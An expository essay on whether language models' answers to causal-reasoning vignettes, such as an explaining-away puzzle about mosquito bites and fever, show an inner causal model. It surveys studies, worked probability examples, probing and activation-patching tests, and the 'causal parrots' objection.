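# Whether answers to text vignettes can show that a language model has an inner causal model

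## What a causal model is, and what it means to have one inside

A vignette is a short written scenario followed by a question. Experimental psychologists use vignettes to study how people reason about causes, because a few sentences are enough to describe a situation with a definite causal structure and ask what follows from it. Researchers now give the same kind of text to large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of writing to predict how a text continues. Some of the conclusions they draw from the answers are about what the network contains.

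*Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) uses a typical vignette. A visitor to a tropical island can catch Ling fever from three types of mosquito, Reb, Mar and Murb. A health check shows that the visitor has the fever, which makes an infected bite from each type more likely. A further test then reveals a bite from a Reb. The question is how likely a bite from a Mar is now.

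A Mar is now less likely, because the Reb bite largely explains the fever, which was the only reason to suspect one.

Suppose a language model gives the same answer. The network may hold something like a diagram, with an arrow from each type of bite to the fever, and work out the answer from it. Or its training text may have contained many puzzles with the same structure, along with their solutions. To judge whether the answer is evidence for the diagram, we first need to define what it means for a network to hold one.

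### Causal models and the questions they answer

A causal model describes which variables influence which, and how, and it predicts the results of interventions as well as observations. A variable can be anything with more than one possible value, such as whether a bite happened, or whether a flame is off, low or high. People usually draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it influences directly. The graph doesn't show how strong the influences are or how several causes combine. A structural causal model (SCM) specifies both by giving each variable a function, X = f(direct causes of X, U), where the noise term U stands for every influence on X that the model omits.

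An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and whether the meat cooks depends on the flame. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has set the flame by hand. In the model, a fixed value replaces the equation for the flame and every other equation stays the same, so the intervention affects the meat but not the gas level. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Learning* defines causation in terms of interventions, so that X is causally related to Y if and only if an intervention that changes X will change Y.

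Seeing a value and setting it therefore support different inferences. In an example from Lagnado (2024), in *Causal Reasoning*, a person who sees the lights on in a house infers that someone is home, but would not infer this after switching the lights on themselves.

Judea Pearl, who developed much of this formalism, sorts questions into three levels. Association questions ask what we can infer from what we see, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervention questions ask what will happen if we do something, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened had something been different, given what did happen, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Pearl (2018) explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a model that can answer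 questions at one level can also answer those below it, but the reverse does not hold. Sales records can't settle what happens if a shop doubles its price, because earlier price rises may have happened in different circumstances. Similarly, a drug trial can't settle what would have happened to a particular treated patient without the drug, because nobody can go back and withhold it from that patient.

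*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states that a higher question does not reduce to a lower one *in general*. Sometimes it does, if one already has the causal graph. When a single third variable Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y, Pearl's formula P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z), summed over the values of Z, gives an interventional answer from observational data. The causal information in that answer comes from the graph, since the data provide only the probabilities.

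### A collider with numbers

Without the Murb mosquitoes, the island story becomes a collider, a structure in which two independent causes share one effect (C1 → E ← C2). C1 is an infected Mar bite, C2 is an infected Reb bite, and E is the fever. Each bite has probability 0.5 and produces the fever with strength 0.8, and nothing else causes the fever.

The causes combine by the noisy-OR rule, which Cruz and colleagues note is the usual choice for such structures. The fever is absent only if no bite transmits it. The probability of fever is therefore 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 with both bites, 0.8 with one, and 0 with none.

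The four combinations of bites are equally likely, so P(E) = 0.25 × (0.96 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0) = 0.64. The fever and a Mar bite occur together with probability 0.25 × (0.96 + 0.8) = 0.44, so P(C1 | E) = 0.44 / 0.64 = 0.69. Once the Reb bite is known, only the two combinations that include it remain, and P(C1 | E, C2) = 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.8) = 0.55. The fall from 0.69 to 0.55 is an example of explaining away, in which one cause of an observed effect becomes less probable when the other cause turns out to be present. The probability stays above 0.5 because a Reb bite fails to transmit the fever one time in five, so the fever is still some evidence of a Mar bite. If the test had ruled out a Reb bite instead, the Mar bite would be certain.

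Now suppose a laboratory infects the visitor directly, which is written do(E = 1). The joint probability of the three variables is P(C1) × P(C2) × P(E | C1, C2). *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines an intervention as deleting the factor for the variable that someone has set. Here that factor is P(E | C1, C2), so only P(C1) × P(C2) remains. Because the laboratory caused the fever, it is no evidence about mosquitoes, and P(C1 | do(E)) = 0.5.

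| Evidence | Probability of C1 under the collider model | Answer from "things that go together" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C2 present | 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| E present | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| E and C2 present | 0.55 | above 0.69 |
| E present, C2 absent | 1.00 | below 0.69 |
| E absent | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| E absent, C2 present | 0.17 | above 0.17 |
| Someone sets E to present | 0.50 | 0.69 |

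The right-hand column shows the answers of a reasoner who treats bites and fever only as a cluster, in which each member makes the others more likely. This reasoner takes the Reb bite as further evidence of a Mar bite, so its answer rises from 0.69, while the causal model's answer falls. Psychologists call this the rich-get-richer bias. The same reasoner cannot distinguish an observed fever from an induced one, so it answers 0.69 in both cases.

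Explaining away does not demonstrate causal knowledge, though, because the 0.55 is an association-level quantity. Anyone with complete medical records for the island could get it by counting, without knowing what causes what. Suppose we reverse the arrows, so that the fever "causes" the bites, add an arrow between the two bites and choose the probabilities to fit. The reversed model then matches the collider in every row of the table except the last, the one with do(E), where it gives 0.69.

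The direction of the effect also depends on how the causes combine. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) derives the condition under which explaining away holds, and shows that it can reverse when causes work jointly. If the fever has probability 0.8 after both bites and 0.1 otherwise, then P(C1 | E) is 0.82, and learning of the Reb bite raises it to 0.89. So when a vignette doesn't state how the causes combine, an answer that looks like crude association may come from a sound causal model with a different rule for combining them.

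Suppose a visitor has both bites and the fever, and the counterfactual question is whether the fever would have occurred without the Mar bite. Give each bite its own noise term, which determines whether that bite transmits the fever. Given that at least one bite did, the probability that the Reb bite did is 0.8 / 0.96 = 0.83. For a new visitor exposed only to a Reb bite, the probability of fever is 0.80. The first probability is slightly higher because the visitor's fever is some evidence that the Reb bite transmitted it. An SCM with differently arranged noise terms could agree on every intervention and still give 0.80 for the counterfactual, so answering counterfactuals requires the functions and the noise as well as the graph.

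Colliders are a good test because the causal and associative answers clearly differ, and several groups have tried them on language models. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on collider vignettes, and *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) fits noisy-OR colliders to the answers. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) measures explaining away as the probability of C1 when E is present and C2 is absent, minus its probability when both are present. In the example here, that is 1.00 − 0.55 = 0.45.

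### Three claims about the same answer

When someone says that a language model "has" a causal model of the island, they might mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is the as-if claim, that the system's answers fit those a given causal model would produce. Answers are the evidence for it, and more varied questions make better evidence, above all questions about interventions. The claim leaves open how the system produces its answers. For example, in questions about the Mar bite that involve only seeing or doing, the Reb bite can be unknown, seen present, seen absent, set to present or set to absent, and so can the fever. That makes twenty-five cases, and a list of twenty-five numbers would answer them all. More generally, Yetman (2025) observes in *Representation in large language models* that a look-up table can realise any finite function that a system with internal representations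 can. But such a table returns only what somebody has already put in, just as a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12.

The encoding claim is that one can read the causal model's variables or relations from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and recomputes that list at each layer. Activations change with every prompt, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the model answers.

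A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They run the network on many vignettes, record the activations, label each vignette by whether it contains, say, a Reb bite, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. Then they test it on new vignettes. Probing is one form of a more general method that *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes, in which researchers present inputs related to a concept, collect the activations and calculate a readout from them.

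It is easy to read too much into a probe's success. If a network's activations tracked only the fever, a probe for the *Mar bite* could still do well by guessing "bite" whenever there is a fever and "no bite" otherwise. With the numbers above, it would be right 74% of the time, against 50% for chance. Information in this statistical sense doesn't require a cognitive system. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Even a perfect probe for all three variables would show only that the network registers who has which bite and who has the fever, not that it represents the causal arrows between them.

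The use claim, which is the one most people have in mind, is that the network computes its answer using that encoded structure. Yetman illustrates the difference between encoding and use with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's layout even when its owner uses it to soak up spilled milk, but then it doesn't help the owner navigate.

To test whether a network uses the information it encodes, researchers have to intervene on its activations. In activation patching, they run the network on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the same place in the other, and let the computation continue. If the output changes, those activations affect it. The collider allows a stricter test. Suppose the visitor has the fever in two stories, but a Reb bite is present in one and ruled out by testing in the other. Researchers copy the activations that supposedly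 encode the Reb bite from the "present" run into the "absent" run. If the network uses a collider with these numbers, its estimate for the Mar bite should fall from 1.00 to 0.55. In a pair of stories without the fever, the same copying should leave the estimate at 0.17. Activations that lower the estimate in both pairs affect the answer, but they don't play the role of C2 in this model.

Evidence for one of these claims only partly supports the others. A language model that uses a causal model must, by definition, encode one. Good answers don't guarantee encoding or use, though, and bad answers don't rule out either. Yetman imagines a traveller who reliably goes the wrong way because they follow a map that is accurate except for its reversed compass rose. A language model could likewise fail a vignette if it had the right structure inside but a faulty procedure for reading off the answer.

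### Whose model, and where it came from

The phrase "causal model" can also refer to a model of the network itself. A network is a causal system in which early activations influence later ones, and those influence the output. A researcher can draw an SCM of this system with activations as its variables, and patching is then an intervention on that SCM. Every network has a causal model in this sense, including the look-up table. The question about vignettes is whether the network contains a causal model of mosquitoes and fever, and showing that some activations cause some output does not answer it. To answer it, the researcher has to match the parts of the network's SCM with the parts of the island model, a procedure known as causal abstraction.

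"World model" is a looser term. It means an internal representation of the state or workings of a domain that a system uses to produce its outputs, and a system can represent the state without representing the workings. In her essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses a spectrum of world models that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed, using the solar system as an example. At the bottom is a look-up table of stored answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Mitchell suggests that a language model's record of who is doing what in a story might be comparable to the orrery, since it follows some of the dynamics but lacks causal knowledge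 of the wider world. A network could therefore have a world model of the island, in the sense that it keeps track of who has been bitten, without having a causal model of it.

A network may have stored a causal model in training, or may build one from the prompt. *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* uses a household collider in which blown fuses and a power cut can each put the lights out. Plenty of ordinary writing describes that arrangement, so a network could have stored the whole structure, or only some familiar remarks about fuses. Reb and Mar mosquitoes are invented, so the particular graph has to come from the prompt. Dettki and colleagues go further by stating in some versions of a vignette that high urbanization causes *high* social mobility and in others that it causes *low* mobility, so stored knowledge of one fixed relation could fit at most one version.

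A stored model would be in the weights and might show up in activations only when a prompt makes it relevant. A model built from the prompt exists only in the activations of that one run. According to Lagnado, people combine the two kinds, using intuitive theories, the commonsense knowledge of a domain, to generate causal models of specific situations. The Ling fever story requires the same combination. It names the mosquitoes and the disease, but readers have to supply the unstated fact that catching the fever won't cause a mosquito bite.

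## What language models answer when given causal vignettes

The classic vignettes were a natural place to start testing language models because psychologists already knew how people answer them. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave twelve well-known vignettes to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, as if it were a participant in a psychology experiment. GPT-3 got six right, and on the other six it made mistakes that people commonly make.

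In one causal vignette, "blickets" are objects that turn on a machine. One object turns the machine on by itself, another doesn't, and the two together also turn it on. GPT-3 correctly answered that only the first object is a blicket. In another vignette, pills A and B are each deadly, while C and D are not. A man takes B and C and dies, and the question is whether he could still have died if he had not taken B. GPT-3 answered several counterfactual questions of this kind correctly.

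Then Binz and Schulz changed the stories slightly. When they retold the pill problem with machines that turn on and off, GPT-3 got some of the questions wrong and contradicted itself in its explanations. In a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, listing the cards in a different order changed GPT-3's answer from right to wrong. Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3's training text included many of these vignettes or similar ones.

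For their last causal test, they therefore used program-generated text to test whether GPT-3 could distinguish seeing from doing. The story concerns three substances, A, B and C, in wine casks. GPT-3 received a list of observations and one of two causal structures: either A causes both B and C (common cause), or B causes A, which causes C (chain). They then asked GPT-3 how many of 20 new casks would contain active C, given that someone had either observed B or set it.

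Under the common cause, observing an active B suggests that A is active, and so that C is too. Setting B gives no information about A, so the estimate for C should not change. Under the chain, setting B and observing it should have the same effect on that estimate. People get this right. GPT-3 gave the same answers for both structures, and these partly fitted the common cause but were wrong for the chain. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 had not used the stated structure at all, and that its success with the common cause was probably an accident. Without the chain version, its answers would have looked like evidence of causal reasoning.

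Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler (2022), in *Investigating Causal Understanding in LLMs*, found that the form of a question affected models' answers even in two-sentence problems. In a typical item, the model is given "My car got dirty. I washed the car" and asked which sentence is the cause of the other. Other items describe coloured balls that hit one another in a chain, or replace the balls with nonsense words, so that a schleep hits a blubb. The researchers sometimes put a solved example before the question and reversed the order of events between the two, so that a model that copied the position of the example's answer would be wrong. With mismatched orders, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 fell by about 0.2. In one mismatched condition it did worse after five examples than after one, which suggests that the extra examples made it more likely to copy the answer's position.

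In a longer write-up under the same title, Hobbhahn and Lieberum warn that they ran no statistical tests. They had also planned to look inside the network, but only the largest GPT-3 model could do the tasks consistently, and they had no access to its weights, so they studied only the models' answers.

### Mops, pencils and whistles

Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, took their vignettes from research on what people mean by words such as "mop". According to HIPE theory, people think of a household object in terms of a causal graph. The object's physical structure and the user's action directly determine whether it does its job. The reason someone made it and the user's goal are more distant causes, which affect the outcome mainly through the structure and the action. So once a story specifies the structure and the action, the distant causes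 should matter much less, an effect psychologists call screening off.

In the baseline story, Jane ties thick cloth to a long stick to wipe up a spill, and John later presses the cloth against another spill. Each altered version spoils one factor: the cloth gets stuck to the stick by accident, plastic bags replace the cloth, John picks up the object absent-mindedly, or he presses the bare wooden end against the water. The questions are whether the spill probably got wiped up, whether the story illustrates the function of a mop, and whether "mop" is the right name. Similar stories cover pencils and whistles.

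GPT-4's answers followed the human pattern closely. Their Spearman correlation with people's answers, which is 1 when two sets of answers have the same rank order, was 0.92 on the seven-point scale that people had used and 0.88 with yes/no answers. GPT-3's correlations were 0.67 and 0.81. The theory's main prediction is that spoiling a direct cause matters more than spoiling the distant cause behind it, and GPT-3's yes/no answers agreed with that in only four of six comparisons. A model's answers can therefore correlate highly with people's even when the model fails some of the comparisons that test the causal structure.

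In their abstract, Musker and Pavlick report evidence that GPT-4 "encodes such structure". All of that evidence consists of answers, so it supports only the claim that GPT-4 answers as if it encoded such structure. They are more careful in their discussion, where they hesitate to treat success on such tests alone as a sign of human-like processing. Researchers had assumed that people pass the HIPE test because their concepts are grounded in the physical world. Musker and Pavlick suggest that if a system that has learned only from text (or from text and images) also passes, then perhaps passing never required that grounding, even in people.

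### Four models and 48 students

Dettki and colleagues used collider vignettes from an experiment that Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published in 2017 with 48 undergraduates. The topics were economics, sociology and the weather, and the students probably knew too little about them to have firm expectations. In one version, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The prompt then describes what someone has observed about a society, and the model has to give a probability from 0 to 100.

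Three of the eleven questions are about the probability of the effect when neither, one or both causes are present. Two are about one cause when only the other is known. The remaining six are about one cause when the effect is present or absent, with the other cause present, absent or unknown.

The students, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all judged the effect more likely when more causes were present. They differed on whether one cause is evidence for the other, which it isn't in a collider when the effect is unknown. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correctly gave answers near 50 whether the other cause was present or absent. The students judged one cause more likely when the other was present, an error called a Markov violation, and GPT-3.5 made the same error to a greater degree.

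The models did worse on explaining away. Dettki and colleagues test whether a model's estimate for one cause falls when the other is shown to be present and rises, a change called augmentation, when the other is shown to be absent. No model got both changes fully right. Gemini's estimate clearly fell but hardly rose, while GPT-4o's rose strongly but fell only weakly. Claude's also rose strongly when the other cause was absent, but it rose when the other cause was present too, which is the wrong direction.

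### Fitting a causal Bayes net to the answers

The vignettes give no probabilities, so an answer of 70 can't be right or wrong by itself. Researchers can check whether one set of assumptions is consistent with all the answers. They do this with a causal Bayes net, which is a causal graph plus probabilities for each variable given its direct causes.

The graph here is the collider. To specify how the two causes combine, Dettki and colleagues use this formula:

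P(E = 1 | C1, C2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·C1 + w·C2 + b)))

Each cause counts as 1 when present and −1 when absent. The causal strength w measures how much a cause matters, and b represents everything else that influences the effect. A third number, c, is the probability that each cause is present before anyone observes anything. In a larger version of the model, the two causes can have different strengths.

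Given values for c, w and b, the rules of probability determine the answers to all eleven questions. The researchers look for the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between these answers and the language model's. They try a coarse grid of values first and then adjust the best ones. GPT-4o's average values were c = 0.44, w = 1.66 and b = 1.31. In the formula, these give a probability of 0.12 for the effect with no cause present, 0.79 with one and 0.99 with both. The students' average values give 0.23, 0.71 and 0.95, so GPT-4o treated the stated causes as closer to both necessary and sufficient than the students did.

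| | Correlation with students' answers | Correlation with fitted collider | Average error of fit (points out of 100) | Causal strength w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | – | 0.77 | 11.8 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.88 | 10.2 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.88 | 9.9 | 1.66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 0.83 | 11.2 | 1.26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 15.4 | 0.60 |

A collider fits the answers of three of the four models better than it fits the students' answers. But Claude's row shows that a correlation of 0.83 is compatible with getting the direction wrong on the judgement for which researchers use colliders. With this formula, a collider whose causes both promote the effect always explains away, whatever their strengths. For Claude's average values, the estimate for one cause should fall from 0.68 to 0.62 when the other turns out to be present, but Claude's answers rose.

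The findings also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier preprint, Dettki and colleagues found that Gemini fitted the collider worst, with an average error of 27 points, and did not explain away, whereas Claude and GPT-4o did. They also found that the models gave the two causes different strengths, and took this as a sign that the models were relying on knowledge of economics or the weather. In the published version, the models differed no more than people in the strengths they gave the two causes. The preprint's example prompt includes an explanation of why each cause works (big cities offer opportunities, for instance) and contrasts high values with low ones. The published example omits the explanations and contrasts high with normal. The version of Gemini may also have changed, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. Still, it is safer to attribute a fitted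 collider to a model with a particular prompt than to the model alone.

Dettki and colleagues also fitted the mutation sampler, a model of how people might go wrong that Davis and Rehder proposed in 2020. It starts from a state in which everything is present or everything is absent, then changes one variable at a time. It spends more time in the more probable states and answers from the states it has visited. A short run stays near its starting point, so the variables seem to go together, while a long run gives the same answers as the exact collider. A run of about four steps fit the students' answers best, and it described them better than the plain collider. For GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, the best runs had 26 to 44 steps, and the extra parameter did not improve the fit enough to justify including it.

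### More than twenty models

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* tests more than twenty models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same eleven questions. The students score about 0.1 on its measure of explaining away, and most of the models score much higher. Most models also treat the causes as independent. However, the explaining-away measure combines the two parts that the 2025 study separated, so a model could score well through augmentation alone.

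This time the researchers fitted a noisy-OR with a leak, which is the probability of the effect when none of the stated causes is present. In the Ling fever story, the leak would cover visitors who catch the fever in a way the story doesn't mention. They then subtracted the leak from the average causal strength. A result near 1 means that the stated causes are sufficient for the effect and that almost nothing else produces it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to 1 in every condition, and most models scored above the students, who gave more weight to unmentioned causes.

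The leak makes the students' weak explaining away look less like a mistake. A leak of 0.3 would lower the measure in the Ling fever example from 0.45 to 0.21, because a fever without a Reb bite would no longer have to come from a Mar. Someone who expects other causes should therefore explain away less. The prompts don't say whether to ignore unmentioned causes, and the researchers acknowledge that people and models may have interpreted this differently. A leak doesn't justify the students' belief that one cause makes the other more likely, because the causes remain independent.

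The 2026 study also uses a stricter test of fit. The researchers estimate the parameters from ten of the eleven questions, predict the answers to the one left out, and repeat this for each question. They score the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average answer. Several models matched or exceeded the students on this score, more often with chain of thought, where the prompt asks the model to reason step by step in writing before giving a number.

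To test whether the answers depended on familiar topics, the researchers replaced the variable names with random strings, such as "High u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8". In other prompts they inserted irrelevant text, either placeholder Latin or sentences from another topic's vignette. They combined both changes with direct and step-by-step answering, for eight conditions in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost identically in all eight. Irrelevant text made many other models' answers fit the collider less well, especially alongside random names, and it weakened explaining away and produced more Markov violations. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied a good deal when it answered directly and much less when it reasoned in writing. The students saw only the original stories, so how much irrelevant text would have affected their answers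 is unknown.

Success with random names is good evidence that a model isn't just recalling facts about urbanization. But the prompt states the causal structure, including that either cause can produce the effect on its own, and a model may have learned from other texts what answers to such problems usually look like. Critics who call language models "causal parrots" make a version of this objection. Written reasoning also makes it harder to tell what is inside the network. A model that writes out the consequences of each cause can read them back from its own text, so it may rely on that text for part of what an inner causal model would otherwise do.

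### What caused what

Collider questions are about how probable something is. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead asked language models which events actually caused an outcome. Philosophers have argued about such questions for decades. In one case, A poisons V's coffee and V dies, but if A hadn't done it, B would have. Most people say that A caused the death, even though V would have died anyway. The case is therefore a counterexample to the simple rule that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened.

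Philosophers draw these cases as neuron diagrams, in which circles fire and then stimulate or block other circles. In the coffee case, C fires and makes D fire, which makes E fire. A would have made E fire through B, but C blocks B. Vervoort and Nikolaev propose a definition that gives the intuitive verdict. Under their definition, C is a cause of E because E would not have fired if C had not fired and B had still been blocked, as it actually was.

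Vervoort and Nikolaev translated 25 diagrams into sentences such as "If C would occur at t1, D would occur at t2", which gave the models no subject matter to draw on. ChatGPT identified the right causes in one case with GPT-3.5 and in 13 with GPT-4. In 2025 they tested newer models, asking only for the earliest causes and telling the models not to show their reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 14 fully right and 9 partly right, DeepSeek-R1 got 10 fully and 15 partly right, and OpenAI's o3-mini got only 2 fully right and 12 wrong. Vervoort and Nikolaev have no firm explanation for o3-mini's result but wonder whether the ban on showing reasoning contributed. All the models failed more often on the most complicated diagrams.

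These tests are small and have no human comparison, and the researchers judged correctness partly by their own intuitions and definition. A follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash included questions about interventions and counterfactuals, which most vignette studies do not ask. Gemini answered 20 of 25 correctly. Vervoort and Nikolaev write that they are tempted to conclude that some models "imagine" causal scenarios as humans do, but they immediately restate this more precisely, saying that the models' answers often coincide with those that imaginative thinking would give. The data support nothing stronger than this as-if claim, and the two researchers stay largely neutral on whether the models "really" reason causally.

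### What a good fit establishes

A causal Bayes net that fits a language model's answers well describes them compactly, as if the model reasoned with that net. Three numbers summarise eleven kinds of judgement, and numbers fitted to ten of them can predict the eleventh. Unrelated answers would not usually allow that, and the poor fit for GPT-3.5 shows that the method can give a negative result. A good fit also counts against some other descriptions of the same language model, such as one in which it assumes that everything goes together.

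The fit is weaker evidence about the arrows, because all eleven collider questions are about observations rather than interventions. As with the island, a causal model with its arrows reversed and an extra arrow between the causes could give the same eleven answers. That model would need up to seven numbers where the collider needs three, which is a good reason to prefer the collider as a description. But a network with billions of weights need not have learned the model that is simplest for a psychologist to write down.

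It is also unclear which quantities to look for inside a model. The 2025 study chose its formula because it fitted better than a noisy-OR, while the 2026 study used a noisy-OR and also obtained good fits. In the noisy-OR, the background parameter sets the probability of the effect when both causes are absent, but in the other formula it sets that probability when exactly one cause is present. Someone looking for the background parameter in a network's activations would have to decide which of these to look for, and the model's answers alone may not settle it.

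The same answers can also come from different procedures. The exact collider's predictions correlate with GPT-4o's answers at 0.879, and the mutation sampler's at 0.881. The first procedure calculates the probabilities directly, while the second estimates them by moving through 26 imagined states and counting. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* labels its Bayes-net question "Mechanism", but its discussion describes such networks as "computational-level targets", which specify what a system computes but not how.

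Such a target can still guide a search inside the network. With GPT-4o's average values, the probability of one cause given the effect is 0.84 when the other cause is absent and 0.49 when it is present. If a network with these values used a collider internally, replacing its activations for "absent" with those for "present" should lower its answer by about 35 points. Testing this requires access to the network's activations.

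## Other explanations for a correct answer, and tests that separate them

Suppose a language model reads the Ling fever story and correctly lowers its estimate for the Mar bite. It may have used a collider, but the same answer could have come about in at least four other ways:

- The training text contained this vignette, or a close copy, along with its solution.
- The model reacts to causal words such as "causes" without keeping track of what causes what.
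- The model relies on everyday knowledge of the topic and would give the same answer if the story described a different causal structure.
- The model repeats causal statements that were common in its training text.

One correct answer can't rule out any of these explanations, but each predicts that the model will fail if researchers change the story in a particular way. A model that recalls a published item should do worse on a new one, and a model that reacts to causal words should give the same answer when cause and effect swap places. A model that relies on everyday knowledge should make mistakes when the story uses invented names or contradicts common sense. A model that repeats statements should fail on relations it has rarely or never read about. It is difficult to make these changes without also changing the causal problem.

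### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, gave the best-known version of the claim that language models only repeat causal statements. Their first example is that air gets colder with altitude. A scientist can work this out from temperature measurements in many places, while a language model can learn it from a Wikipedia article that already states it. Zečević and colleagues argue that understanding means learning from the measurements, which reading the article does not involve. A model that learns from statements will also learn false ones, which would explain why it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

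They make this precise with a meta SCM, an SCM whose observations answer interventional questions about another SCM. Their example uses the fact that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth causes both. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a country is wealthy. A wealthy country eats a lot of chocolate if a second coin lands heads, and has many laureates if a third does. Poor countries do neither. A quarter of all countries have many laureates, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do, because they are all wealthy. Making a country eat a lot of chocolate would have no effect on its laureates, so P(many laureates | do(chocolate)) is still a quarter.

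A sentence stating that wealth causes both chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes can establish how the two are causally related, which the figures alone can't do. In the meta SCM (structural causal model), the causal graph is itself the value of a variable, so someone who only observes that value can answer a question about an intervention.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and giving that fact minimizes its training error. They call this "correlation of causal facts". To prove this conjecture, they would have to find the causal facts in the training data, show that giving those facts minimizes training error, and show that models do give them. They consider the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, and their experiments address only the third. Their claim that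 language models "cannot be causal" therefore goes well beyond what they tested.

According to a theorem about Pearl's three levels, observational data cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions. This would be a serious problem for language models if their training text only recorded what happened to occur together, but it also describes interventions and their results, in reports of drug trials, repair manuals and stories about children who touch hot stoves. Zečević and colleagues accept this, and call it a possible "loop hole" in the theorem. They count a model as causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right interventional fact, wherever that fact came from.

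So the disagreement is about whether a model can do more than return the facts it has read. Text contains general rules and worked solutions as well as single facts, and a network that had learned a general procedure could apply it to mosquitoes that no text mentions. The reply shows only that a network could do this.

Feng, Qu and colleagues, in *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, studied OLMo and BLOOM, whose training text is open to researchers, and found that the models are good at recognizing causal relations that occur frequently in that text. We would expect this from a model that only repeats what it has read, but a model that had learned an inner causal model would probably also do best on the relations it had read most about, so the finding doesn't separate the two explanations. Tests with unfamiliar relations are more informative, but many existing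 tests don't use them. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) surveys 39 datasets and tasks and concludes that a significant proportion of them can be passed by "causal parrots", models that repeat causal statements from their training text.

### New items and reversed arrows

Zečević and colleagues also gave models 20 questions about causal chains. In the simplest, A causes B and B causes C, and the question is whether A causes C. Longer chains had up to ten variables. Some questions were about the middle of a chain, and others shuffled the statements or used random letters. GPT-3 got 45% right, the German model Luminous 50% and Meta's OPT 20%.

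GPT-4 got all 20 questions right, but an earlier version of the paper was already online when OpenAI trained the model. The researchers had also sent their questions to an earlier OpenAI model through a commercial service whose terms allowed the company to use them. They suspect that GPT-4 had seen the questions, but say they can't prove it.

Any published vignette can end up in the training data of newer models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, also counts close paraphrases and familiar benchmark formats as contamination. So a newly written story about mosquitoes isn't entirely new if it follows the usual format of an explaining-away puzzle. The best protection is to generate items whose correct answers vary, as Binz and Schulz did with their wine casks.

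The chain questions also show how well a model can score by relying on causal words. A model that answers "yes" to every question gets 75% right, because most of the chains do connect the two variables. With solved examples placed before the question, Luminous's score rose to 75% and OPT's to 80%, largely because each began giving the same answer almost every time.

One control for this is a minimal pair, which is two stories with nearly the same words but different causal structures. For example, the Ling fever story could have a twin in which the fever comes first and attracts mosquitoes of each type independently. In the original, learning of a Reb bite lowers the probability of a Mar bite from 0.69 to 0.55. In the twin, once we know that the visitor has the fever, a Reb bite is no evidence about a Mar bite, so the estimate should not change. A model that only reacts to the words "bite",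 "fever" and "cause" would likely treat the two stories the same way. GPT-3 failed a test of this kind when it gave the same answers about the casks for both causal structures.

### Familiar words and the CLadder benchmark

Everyday knowledge is harder to control for, because it can help a model or mislead it. Zečević and colleagues tested this with short chains such as "rising temperatures melt the poles, which raises the sea level". In some versions they replaced one link with "people walking faster", so that the chain contradicted common sense, and in others they used invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. Familiar content seems to have helped GPT-3, which got three of the five chains based on the real-world example right but none of the six invented ones. It seems to have distracted GPT-4, which got all six invented chains right and made its two mistakes on chains with familiar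 content. According to the researchers, GPT-4 had brought in outside assumptions. After it was shown examples of step-by-step reasoning, it kept to the stated information and got everything right.

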